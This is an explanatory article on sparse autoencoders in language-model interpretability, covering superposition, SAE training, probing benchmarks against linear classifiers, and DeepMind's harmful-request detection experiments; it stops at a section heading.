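# Why Google DeepMind's interpretability team scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders

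## What are sparse autoencoders, and what were they expected to do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies how a trained network arrives at its outputs. From 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities devoted much of the field's effort to SAEs. On 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs had done worse than a much simpler tool at detecting harmful requests, and wrote that DeepMind's interpretability team was giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

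### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each of its layers, it computes an activation, a long list of numbers, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from a shared running vector called the residual stream and adds its own output to it. Earlier layers pass information to later ones only through the residual stream, so researchers often measure activations there.

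The numbers in an activation are hard to interpret one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron (a single position in an activation) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation starts from the idea that a model stores a concept as a direction, a particular mix of many numbers, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present. For example, Nanda (2024), the head of the DeepMind team, describes "king" in his talk *Mechanistic Interpretability* as roughly the direction for male plus the direction for royalty.

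A space has room for only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions. If a model needed such a direction for every concept, it could hold no more concepts than its activations have numbers. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks can get round this limit. They trained a network to store five artificial features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, so that two seldom occurred together, the network stored extra features in directions that were not at right angles, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carried over to real networks, but two years later Nanda still called superposition the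 field's best guess at why some neurons respond to unrelated things.

Superposition causes interference between concepts. Suppose a model with two-number activations represents three concepts: A along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (0.6, 0.8). A text that contains only C, at strength 5, produces the activation 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Measuring this activation along A gives 3, and along B gives 4, although neither concept is in the text. When most concepts are absent most of the time, such false readings are rare enough that the model can still work despite them.

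### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE is meant to undo this mixing. It contains a dictionary of directions, with many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and has a fixed direction and a strength that changes from token to token. Anthropic's papers call latents "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" to distinguish the entries an SAE has learned from the concepts the language model may actually use.

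The encoder comes first. It multiplies the activation x by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned bias, which gives one raw score for each latent. An activation function σ then sets most of the scores to zero (the name is standard, and has nothing to do with the activations of the language model). The scores that survive are the strengths. Finally the decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a bias of its own. In symbols:

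f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here f(x) is the list of strengths and x̂ the rebuilt activation. The gap between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error.

Researchers have used several activation functions. ReLU, the earliest choice, sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU has a separate learned threshold for each latent, and it sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

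Suppose the three directions from before form a tiny dictionary, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the activation is (3, 4). The raw scores are then 3 for A, 4 for B, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for C.

| Activation function | Strengths of A, B, C | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) |
| ReLU, bias of −4 on each latent | 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
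| TopK with K = 1 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 4.5 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) |

If only one latent can be active, C at strength 5 reconstructs the activation exactly. Plain ReLU keeps all three scores, so the reconstruction overshoots. Adding a negative bias sets A and B to zero but also cuts C from 5 to 1. A real encoder can partly compensate with larger weights. Still, the example shows the advantage that Lieberum and colleagues see in TopK and JumpReLU, which is that choosing the active latents interferes less with estimating their strengths.

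Training sets the weights, the biases and the directions. It runs over a very large number of activations (8 billion in Bricken and colleagues' case) and lowers a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The penalty grows with the use of latents. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much error to accept for a sparser result. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' strengths (L1), while Gemma Scope's SAEs penalise the number of active latents. The average of that number over many tokens is L0, the usual measure of how sparse an SAE is. Because a count changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient for ordinary training, so Lieberum and colleagues train their thresholds with an approximate gradient.

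In the example, A at strength 3 and B at strength 4 together rebuild (3, 4) without error, as C does alone at strength 5. The penalty favors C, whether it uses the L1 sum (5 for C, 7 for A and B) or the number of active latents (one for C, two for A and B). If the dictionary had no C, the best reconstruction from a single latent would be B at strength 4, with a squared error of 9.

The L1 penalty has the side effect of making strengths too low. With λ = 1, the lowest loss comes from C at strength 4.5, because the small error adds less to the loss than the last half unit of strength would. A penalty on the number of nonzero strengths would leave C at 5. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) called the L1 penalty's effect "shrinkage" and believed that it significantly harmed their SAEs.

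The loss rewards accuracy and sparsity, but nothing in it measures whether the results are meaningful. In 2024, Nanda described the researchers' bet that if a readable sparse decomposition exists, searching for sparsity alone will find it.

### Probes, AUROC, steering and autointerp

A *linear probe* is a classifier for one property that the researcher has picked in advance. The researcher gathers texts, labels each one (as a harmful or a harmless request, for instance), records the model's activations on them and fits a direction w along which the two groups separate. In *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the probe multiplies an activation by w and turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w to make these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A probe is dense if it may use every dimension of the activation. Researchers need new labels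 to probe for each new property, whereas an SAE learns its whole dictionary from unlabelled text, and people find out afterwards what the latents respond to. Researchers can also combine the two by training a classifier on the strengths of an SAE's latents. Such an SAE probe is k-sparse if it may use only k latents.

*AUROC* is a common score for classifiers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) shortens the name to AUC and defines it as the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The score does not depend on the cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless".

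*Steering* means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. Wu and colleagues write it as h + αw, where h is the activation, w is the direction and α is the strength. The direction can come from an SAE's decoder or from labelled data, for example by subtracting the average activation on negative texts from the average on positive ones. Templeton and colleagues used a related method, clamping, in which the researcher holds one latent at a fixed strength whatever the text.

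*Autointerp*, short for automated interpretability, uses a language model to describe latents. The model reads passages on which a latent was active and writes a description. To score the description, a model uses it to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. Templeton and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to compare 100 random latents with 100 random neurons this way, and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average. This shows that descriptions fit latents better than neurons, but not whether latents are the units in which the model being studied computes.

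### What people hoped for in 2023 and 2024

The largest hope predates the SAE papers. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be justifiably confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they thought the most promising route was to list every feature in the model. Researchers could then check that no feature for deception takes part in certain computations, and could also catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, later called this plan "enumerative safety" and thought that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs as a step towards it. In the same exchange, Nanda recalled very ambitious early hopes that SAEs would reveal unknown concepts, represent them crisply and ideally leave nothing out.

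Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made the method look workable: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. The Anthropic team studied in detail an SAE that split the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron did the same job. When the researchers switched the latent off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the latent affected the model's behaviour and didn't just reflect a pattern in the data. They chose this case because it was easy to check. More generally, they expected a good decomposition to let them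 watch for a given feature while the model runs, and change the model's behaviour predictably by turning features up or down.

A one-layer model is very weak, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial system. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that it could, using Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The best-known latent was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers clamped this latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to errors in code. When they clamped it to a strongly negative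 value, the model responded to a faulty program with the output that a correct version would have produced. The researchers also found latents for deception, flattery, bias and the production of bioweapons, but they warned against reading much into their existence, since a model may well represent the concept of lying without telling lies itself.

The same paper showed that a full list was far off. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had a latent depended mostly on how often it came up in the data. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion working latents, but about 65% of the 34 million latents in the largest SAE were never active on a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought the complete set was probably orders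 of magnitude larger than what they had found, and that finding all of it with existing methods would take more computing power than training Claude had.

Templeton and colleagues also made an early comparison between SAE latents and simpler tools. For a few concepts, they built a direction by subtracting the activations on one or a few negative examples from those on positive ones. They could not interpret these directions, and in most cases steering with them failed where steering with a latent worked. The test was modest because a probe normally learns from far more examples, and they left open whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice. They stressed instead that an SAE takes a lot of compute to train, but only once, and then supplies millions of directions, while each probe needs its own data.

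That initial expense kept most outside researchers from working with SAEs for larger models, so in August 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. It covers every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open language model, and a few layers of the 27-billion version. Each layer that it covers fully has separate SAEs for the residual stream and for the outputs of the layer's two main components. Training the collection took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Lieberum and colleagues hoped that such work would one day help to correct false statements by models, explain unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. In 2025 Google extended the collection with Gemma Scope 2, which, according to *A Mechanistic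 Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers the whole Gemma 3 family.

In a talk a few weeks before the first release, Nanda said that SAEs were the team's current focus and that he felt "pretty optimistic" about them. He considered the Golden Gate Bridge experiment good evidence that SAEs find real structure, but said this was not yet proven. He called for tests on real tasks before the field went too far in making SAEs its main tool.

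### Measuring progress without an answer key

Such tests were scarce partly because it was hard to define a good SAE. The activation (3, 4) can come from concept C alone, or from A and B together. An SAE represents it as C because that takes one concept instead of two. Checking whether this is correct requires knowing which concepts the model was using, and no list of a language model's true concepts exists.

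Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their work but found none that satisfied them. One candidate measured the total information in the SAE and its output, but it did not generally match their own judgment of which latents were interpretable. They relied instead on manual inspection, how often latents were active, reconstruction error, and tests on toy models whose features they had chosen themselves. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a proxy for interpretability, but said they could not tell whether it captured what they cared about.

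By the time of Gemma Scope, researchers usually judged SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs of the same size with different values of λ and plotted error against L0; the better design has less error at the same L0. They measured error in two ways. The first was how much worse the model predicted the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation during a run. The second was the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. Both measures take little compute and are easy to improve on, but Lieberum and colleagues noted that the field had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. The DeepMind team later called for much less work of this kind.

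Reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, can be low even when the SAE misses most of the features in the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, applied four leading SAE designs to artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, so these percentages may not hold for Gemma or Claude.

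SAEs can instead be tested on tasks whose right answers are known independently. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that an SAE that improves our understanding of a model should also improve performance on some task that is hard to fake. Gemma Scope's list of open problems already included such tasks, including detecting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). SAEs were to be compared with "fair baselines", meaning the best simple methods already available.

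## Do SAE features classify text better than ordinary classifiers?

On most datasets, SAE features do not classify text better than ordinary classifiers. In February 2025, a month before the DeepMind team's announcement, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets. The SAE probes had no consistent advantage, even when training data was scarce or faulty, where the researchers had most expected one. Nanda was the senior author, and the paper appeared that summer at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

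There was good reason to expect SAEs to help when few labelled texts are available. An activation in Gemma-2-9B, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, has about 3,500 numbers, while an SAE may represent it with around a hundred active latents. With only a few labelled texts, many directions in a 3,500-dimensional space will separate them by chance. If one latent already represents the property being classified, a classifier only has to find that latent. But an SAE also loses part of every activation, which an ordinary probe can still use, so SAEs improve classification only if their advantage outweighs this loss.

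### Two hopeful results from 2024

Anthropic researchers tested this first, in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents and on raw activations to tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They described the results as preliminary, and they had added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data. For each latent, they took its highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling), and they did the same for each dimension of the raw activations. The SAE classifier did as well as the raw-activation classifier or slightly better on prompts written by a model, but slightly worse on a test set labelled "human". The largest gap was on prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages or encoded, where the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier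 0.90.

The latents also exposed a flaw in the training data. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. Such instructions happened to be more common in the harmless training prompts. Bricken and colleagues wrote three endings in this style and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers, including the one that had never used an SAE, rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. Endings that the researchers found by inspecting raw activations, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective.

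Later in 2024, Kantamneni and Engels published "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", a blog post on a two-week project in which they tested SAE probes on more than 60 datasets. The SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time across all training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. When the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets, and with more noise they won on over 60%. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's tools.

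A win rate doesn't measure the size of the wins and losses. Subhash and Josh noted that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there was very little data. The post now opens with a retraction that describes the later results as "substantially more negative" and withdraws the recommendation.

### The 113 datasets and the competing methods

For the full paper, Kantamneni and colleagues gathered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some are easy, such as checking whether a text contains a certain phrase. Others are hard even for people, such as judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The rest include detecting spam and hate speech, identifying an athlete's sport or the emotion in a tweet, and deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. The texts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the average test set has 1,945 examples.

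To build an SAE probe, the researchers ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 20, the layer where ordinary classifiers did best. A Gemma Scope SAE turned this activation into latent strengths. They then gave each latent i a score:

dᵢ = |average strength of i on positive texts − average strength of i on negative texts|

They scored each latent by the difference between its average strengths on the two classes, so a latent that averages 2.0 on spam and 0.1 on other messages scores 1.9. They then fitted a logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, on only the k latents with the highest scores. With k = 16 the probe is easy to read, and with k = 128 it is more accurate. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that selecting latents by this score can favor one with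 large strengths over one with smaller strengths that separates the classes better. They add that correcting for scale helped in the earlier work only when k was below 32.

Five methods on the raw activations served as baselines:

- logistic regression;
- logistic regression after compressing the activations to the few directions in which they vary most (PCA regression);
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the most similar training examples;
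- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a small neural network.

Each method had ten settings to choose from. Plain logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

Kantamneni and colleagues also had to choose among the many Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20. In a trial on all the datasets, less sparse SAEs (those with a higher L0) gave better probes, while the number of latents hardly mattered. They therefore used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three sizes (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents). They chose these SAEs and k partly by test scores, which would, if anything, make the SAEs look better than they are. Tyagi and Heimersheim saw the same pattern in spam detection, where an SAE with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse than one with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 408.

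### The "quiver of arrows" test

With many SAEs, several values of k and 113 datasets, some SAE probe will come out ahead somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". They imagine a practitioner who has a set of methods P (the quiver), trains all of them, and picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. Only then does the practitioner measure that one method on the test data. In symbols:

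p* = the method in P with the highest validation AUROC

score(P) = test AUROC of p*

gain from SAEs = score(baselines and SAE probes) − score(baselines alone)

Suppose three methods score as follows on some dataset:

| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| SAE probe | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Without the SAE probe, the practitioner picks logistic regression and gets 0.89. Adding the SAE probe lowers the result to 0.88, because the practitioner picks it instead. A researcher who picked the method with the highest test score would have kept logistic regression and seen no loss. Under that rule, adding a method can never lower the result, because the highest number in a list cannot fall when the list gets longer. Even a useless method would seem to help a little on average, because it would score highest on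 some datasets by chance.

The test may be slightly unfair to SAEs, because adding several SAE probes at once gives the practitioner more chances to pick one that fits the validation data by accident. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with baselines directly on test AUROC, the SAE probes still did worse on average in every condition.

### Plentiful, scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

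Under standard conditions, each method had up to 1,024 training examples, split evenly between the two classes. An SAE probe scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the set of available methods slightly lowered the average test AUROC. The researchers were not surprised, because an SAE can add little when a probe already has plenty of clean data.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested harder conditions that were meant to bring out the advantage of SAE probes. For scarce data, they tried 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. For class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. On average across the datasets, SAE probes brought no meaningful gain at any setting. The practitioner still chose them on up to 40 datasets at some settings in each condition. With very few examples, this was partly because several methods often had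 perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favor of the SAE.

Wrong labels make validation data unreliable, so the researchers used a different comparison for label noise. They flipped up to half of the training labels and compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the smallest dictionary. The SAE probe did better on many individual datasets, but it was no better on average and did poorly as the noise increased. The blog post had reported the largest advantage for SAE probes when labels were noisy. The paper used a different SAE, number of latents, probe-fitting method and collection of datasets, so it's hard to say which change removed the advantage.

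They repeated the standard tests and those with scarce, unbalanced or noisy data on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using SAEs from another research group. SAE probes again had no overall advantage, although they did clearly better on a few datasets under standard conditions. They also compared eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Newer designs tended to give slightly better probes, but the trend was small compared with the spread between SAEs and was not statistically significant.

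### When the test text differs from the training text

A probe in real use will encounter text unlike its training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested how well probes classify such text on eight tasks. They translated the text in three tasks, and in three others they altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters. For the last two, they used existing test sets with unusually hard examples of grammar and logical inference. Logistic regression generally performed better than the SAE probe.

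One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent, which responded to mentions of living rooms and parlours, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the test text into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, not far above guessing. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, and found that the latent was most active on the English words and did not respond to the French ones. In their earlier post, Subhash and Josh had found the same failure with "control group" in Spanish, German and French, and blamed it on Google having trained the Gemma SAEs mostly on English text.

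If they are right, this failure reflects the training data of one family of SAEs as much as the method. Anthropic's SAE classifier did well on translated prompts, and the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to several languages. But translation can't explain all of the poor results, because SAE probes also did badly on the logical inference task and on telling politicians from other people, neither of which involved a change of language.

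Latents that fitted the training data by coincidence were not the main reason the SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar text. The researchers tested this on the three worst tasks, using the eight highest-scoring latents for each. They had one language model describe the latents and another, OpenAI's o1, rank the descriptions by relevance, then removed the least relevant latents. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for logical inference, much less than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar text. Removing latents did not help on the politician task, and the researchers concluded that it needed all eight.

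The ranking was not fully reliable either. For "living room", o1 ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, but that latent scored 0.648 on the French text, slightly higher than the living-room latent.

### How pooling made SAE probes look better

The SAE probes had so far used only the last token of each text, as most probing studies do. Anthropic's classifiers had combined all the tokens, which might explain why they did better. Kantamneni and colleagues could not repeat Anthropic's test because they didn't have its data, so they tried combining tokens by max-pooling on a random sample of their own datasets.

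Max-pooling suits SAE latents. If a latent stands for dangerous pathogens, its highest value in a prompt shows whether pathogens came up anywhere. A single dimension of a raw activation has no such meaning, so its highest value over a text is hard to use. Max-pooled raw activations did poorly in the new tests, which suggests that Anthropic's SAE classifiers had been compared with a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that more flexible, attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

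Kantamneni and colleagues built such a baseline. An attention-pooled probe learns two directions, q and v. The first sets how much each token counts, and the second scores the token for the property:

weight of token t = exp(xₜ · q) / sum of exp(xₛ · q) over all tokens s

score of the text = sum over all tokens t of (weight of t) × (xₜ · v)

Here xₜ is the raw activation at token t. The weights add up to 1, so the probe can concentrate on the few tokens that matter. It needs no SAE. Once this baseline entered the comparison, more than half of the SAE probes' wins disappeared:

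| SAE method | Baseline method | Datasets on which the SAE won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention-pooled, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The paper gives the sample size as 60 datasets but lists results for 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. These counts are too small for the exact rates to mean much, though the direction is clear. On hate speech, for instance, the best pooled SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.788, above the last-token baseline's 0.722 but below the attention-pooled probe's 0.812. On tweets expressing happiness, the pooled SAE probe kept its lead, but only by 0.853 to 0.851.

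### Mislabelled sentences and full stops

An SAE probe is easier to interpret than an ordinary one because researchers can look up what its latents respond to. Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in their datasets this way.

The first was in CoLA, a widely used collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent, with an AUROC of 0.76, seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. It was also strongly active on some sentences that CoLA mislabels as grammatical, such as "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco." Finding such errors did not require an SAE, although it had seemed to at first. The researchers found the same kind, including the sentence about tobacco, by listing the sentences labeled grammatical that plain logistic regression most confidently called ungrammatical.

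To estimate how many labels were wrong, they had three large language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences. The majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of the sentences, compared with 13% in an earlier check with human judges. The 25% figure deserves some caution because Subhash and Josh had reported that the models' verdicts depended on the wording of the instructions, which also asked about punctuation.

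CoLA did produce one result in favour of SAEs. On the sentences where the models' verdict contradicted the label, the single latent matched the models' verdict most often, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then, considerably further behind, logistic regression. Subhash and Josh had explained that a trained probe learns from wrong labels, whereas training on CoLA never changed the latent. However, the three classifiers were about equally accurate on all the sentences together, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression on the correctly labelled ones. It would be the better choice only for someone who already suspected the labels and wanted to know which to check.

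The other fault was in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, where the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space. One latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, although its automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", had nothing to do with authorship. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Here too, an ordinary classifier revealed the same fault. When the researchers ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it gave its highest scores to punctuation.

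Kantamneni and colleagues still saw advantages for SAEs in this kind of work. Anyone can use public tools to look up a latent and its description, while the researchers had to set up their own search to interpret the baseline. An SAE probe also separates several patterns that a single linear probe combines, so it might reveal a fault that is only the second or third strongest signal.

A high score for one latent is weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept in the label, because a few of its tens of thousands of latents will match almost any label. Another latent in the study, described as responding to mathematical or programming notation, scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on four datasets, three of them about news topics. The study attributed this to differences in text length. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested how well latents can match concepts by chance, using SAEs trained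 with some weights fixed at random values or held close to their random starting point. When texts were classified using only the best latent for each concept, these SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.72 for normal SAEs and 0.50 for guessing.

### A contrary result on toxic text

In the same month as the 113-dataset study, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that SAE features did beat ordinary probes. The researchers also used Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, and tested detection of jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. Their method differed in that they added up each latent's strength over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and gave the classifier the whole dictionary instead of a small selection.

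On toxic text, this method had an F1 score of 0.85 to 0.90, against 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on raw activations. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1.0. The lead was less clear when the researchers trained on text in one language, such as German, and tested on another, such as Chinese. The full set of latents gave the highest individual scores, but a small selection did better on average and varied less. Training on English and testing on other languages lowered the F1 score by 15 to 20%.

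Kantamneni and colleagues replied that Gallifant and colleagues had compared a method that uses every token with a baseline that uses only the last one. They argued that researchers should put as much effort into improving the baseline as the SAE probe. They also tried replacing latents' strengths with 0 or 1 in their pooled test, and the results got worse. This reply weakens the contrary finding but doesn't refute it, because their test used each latent's maximum instead of its sum, and 128 latents instead of all of them.

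*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 survey, argues that the two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. They differ in how they combine tokens (pooling), which latents they use, how they train the classifier and what they compare it with, and the survey warns against attributing their disagreement to pooling alone. The most useful comparison would test the summed 0-or-1 latents against an attention-pooled probe on the same toxic text, but neither group ran it.

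### Tests on GPT-4o and results from 2026

OpenAI researchers found a partial advantage for SAEs on a much larger model, GPT-4o. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, April 2025) tested an SAE with about half a million latents on detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat a last-token probe on raw activations, except on sentiment with little training data, where the last token seemed to carry most of the information and pooling seemed to add noise. Tillman and Mossing confirmed that max-pooling helps with latents but not with raw activations. They did not try an attention-pooled baseline, which had removed most of the SAE's wins on Gemma.

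Tillman and Mossing also tested a "prompted probe". They added a question after the text, such as whether it contained harassment, and probed the last token of this longer prompt. The prompted probe needed the fewest labelled examples and worked better on unfamiliar text, though the SAE probe matched it with enough training data. Because the added question requires extra computation for every text, they recommended SAE probes for monitors that can't spare it. They also tested how well probes carried over to text in a different language or format. In two of the four cases, SAE probes carried over less well than simple last-token probes, much as on Gemma.

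Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed the gap between SAEs and linear classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped for tests on models whose true features are known, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations with known features. On the 4,096 most frequent features, linear probes had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Because the labels are exact, neither mislabelled examples nor a poor choice of datasets can explain the difference. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found a similar gap on a small collection of photographs, where a linear classifier on the original representation had an F1 of 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best combination of SAE latents. However, the linear classifier had an advantage because it had more help from labels, and the comparison used the same images for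 training and testing.

Tyagi and Heimersheim studied classification with only 1 to 10 positive examples. In their spam test, they had a language model write extra examples in the style of the real ones. SAE probes kept improving when there were 10 or 20 times as many positive examples, while the benefit for linear probes levelled off. A classifier that compares each text with the average of each class got much worse. The extra examples were often very similar to one another, so SAE probes may be less easily misled by repetitive training data. However, spam is an easy task, and they tested this on only one model.

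## Do SAE features detect harmful requests more reliably on unfamiliar data?

Smith and colleagues on the DeepMind team found that SAE probes detected harmful requests less reliably than a dense probe on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what they had predicted. They chose this task because success is easy to measure, people outside interpretability care about it, and SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage.

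The team expected a probe restricted to a few SAE latents to generalise better to unfamiliar data than a dense probe would. A dense probe can combine many faint patterns in its training data, and some of those may be spurious correlations. For instance, if the harmful training prompts happen to be longer than the harmless ones, the probe may rely on length, which would make it less accurate on data where length is unrelated to harm. The team assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE had a latent or a small group of latents for each. A probe limited to those latents would have less room to fit accidental patterns. The team expected no such advantage on familiar data, because a dense probe learns directly from the labels.

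### The prompts and the probes

The probes' task was to detect harmful user requests. A harmful request counted as harmful whether the model refused it or a jailbreak got the model to comply.

Smith and colleagues took their training prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They added disguised harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that look harmful because they contain the text of a harmful request. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set came from other sources and used types of disguise and look-alike that were absent from the training data. When disguises differed in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training data to make the test harder.

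| | Training and validation | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench (harmful requests), OR-Bench (prompts that models often refuse by mistake), an internal chat dataset |
| Types of disguised harmful prompt | 4 | 2 new ones |
| Types of harmless prompt that look harmful | 2 | 2 new ones |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

The model was Gemma 2 9B IT, which Google trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Probes worked most reliably at layer 20. Pooling the tokens by taking the highest value over all of them was generally best, but using only the token that marks the end of the user's message worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about harm at that token, which could explain why pooling helped less here than in Anthropic's bioweapons test.

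They tested single latents and k-sparse probes with k from 2 to 50. They chose the latents in two ways, which gave similar results. One was to rank them by difference in average strength, as in the 113-dataset study. The other was to fit a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then refit it without the penalty on the remaining latents.

### Near-perfect scores for the dense probe

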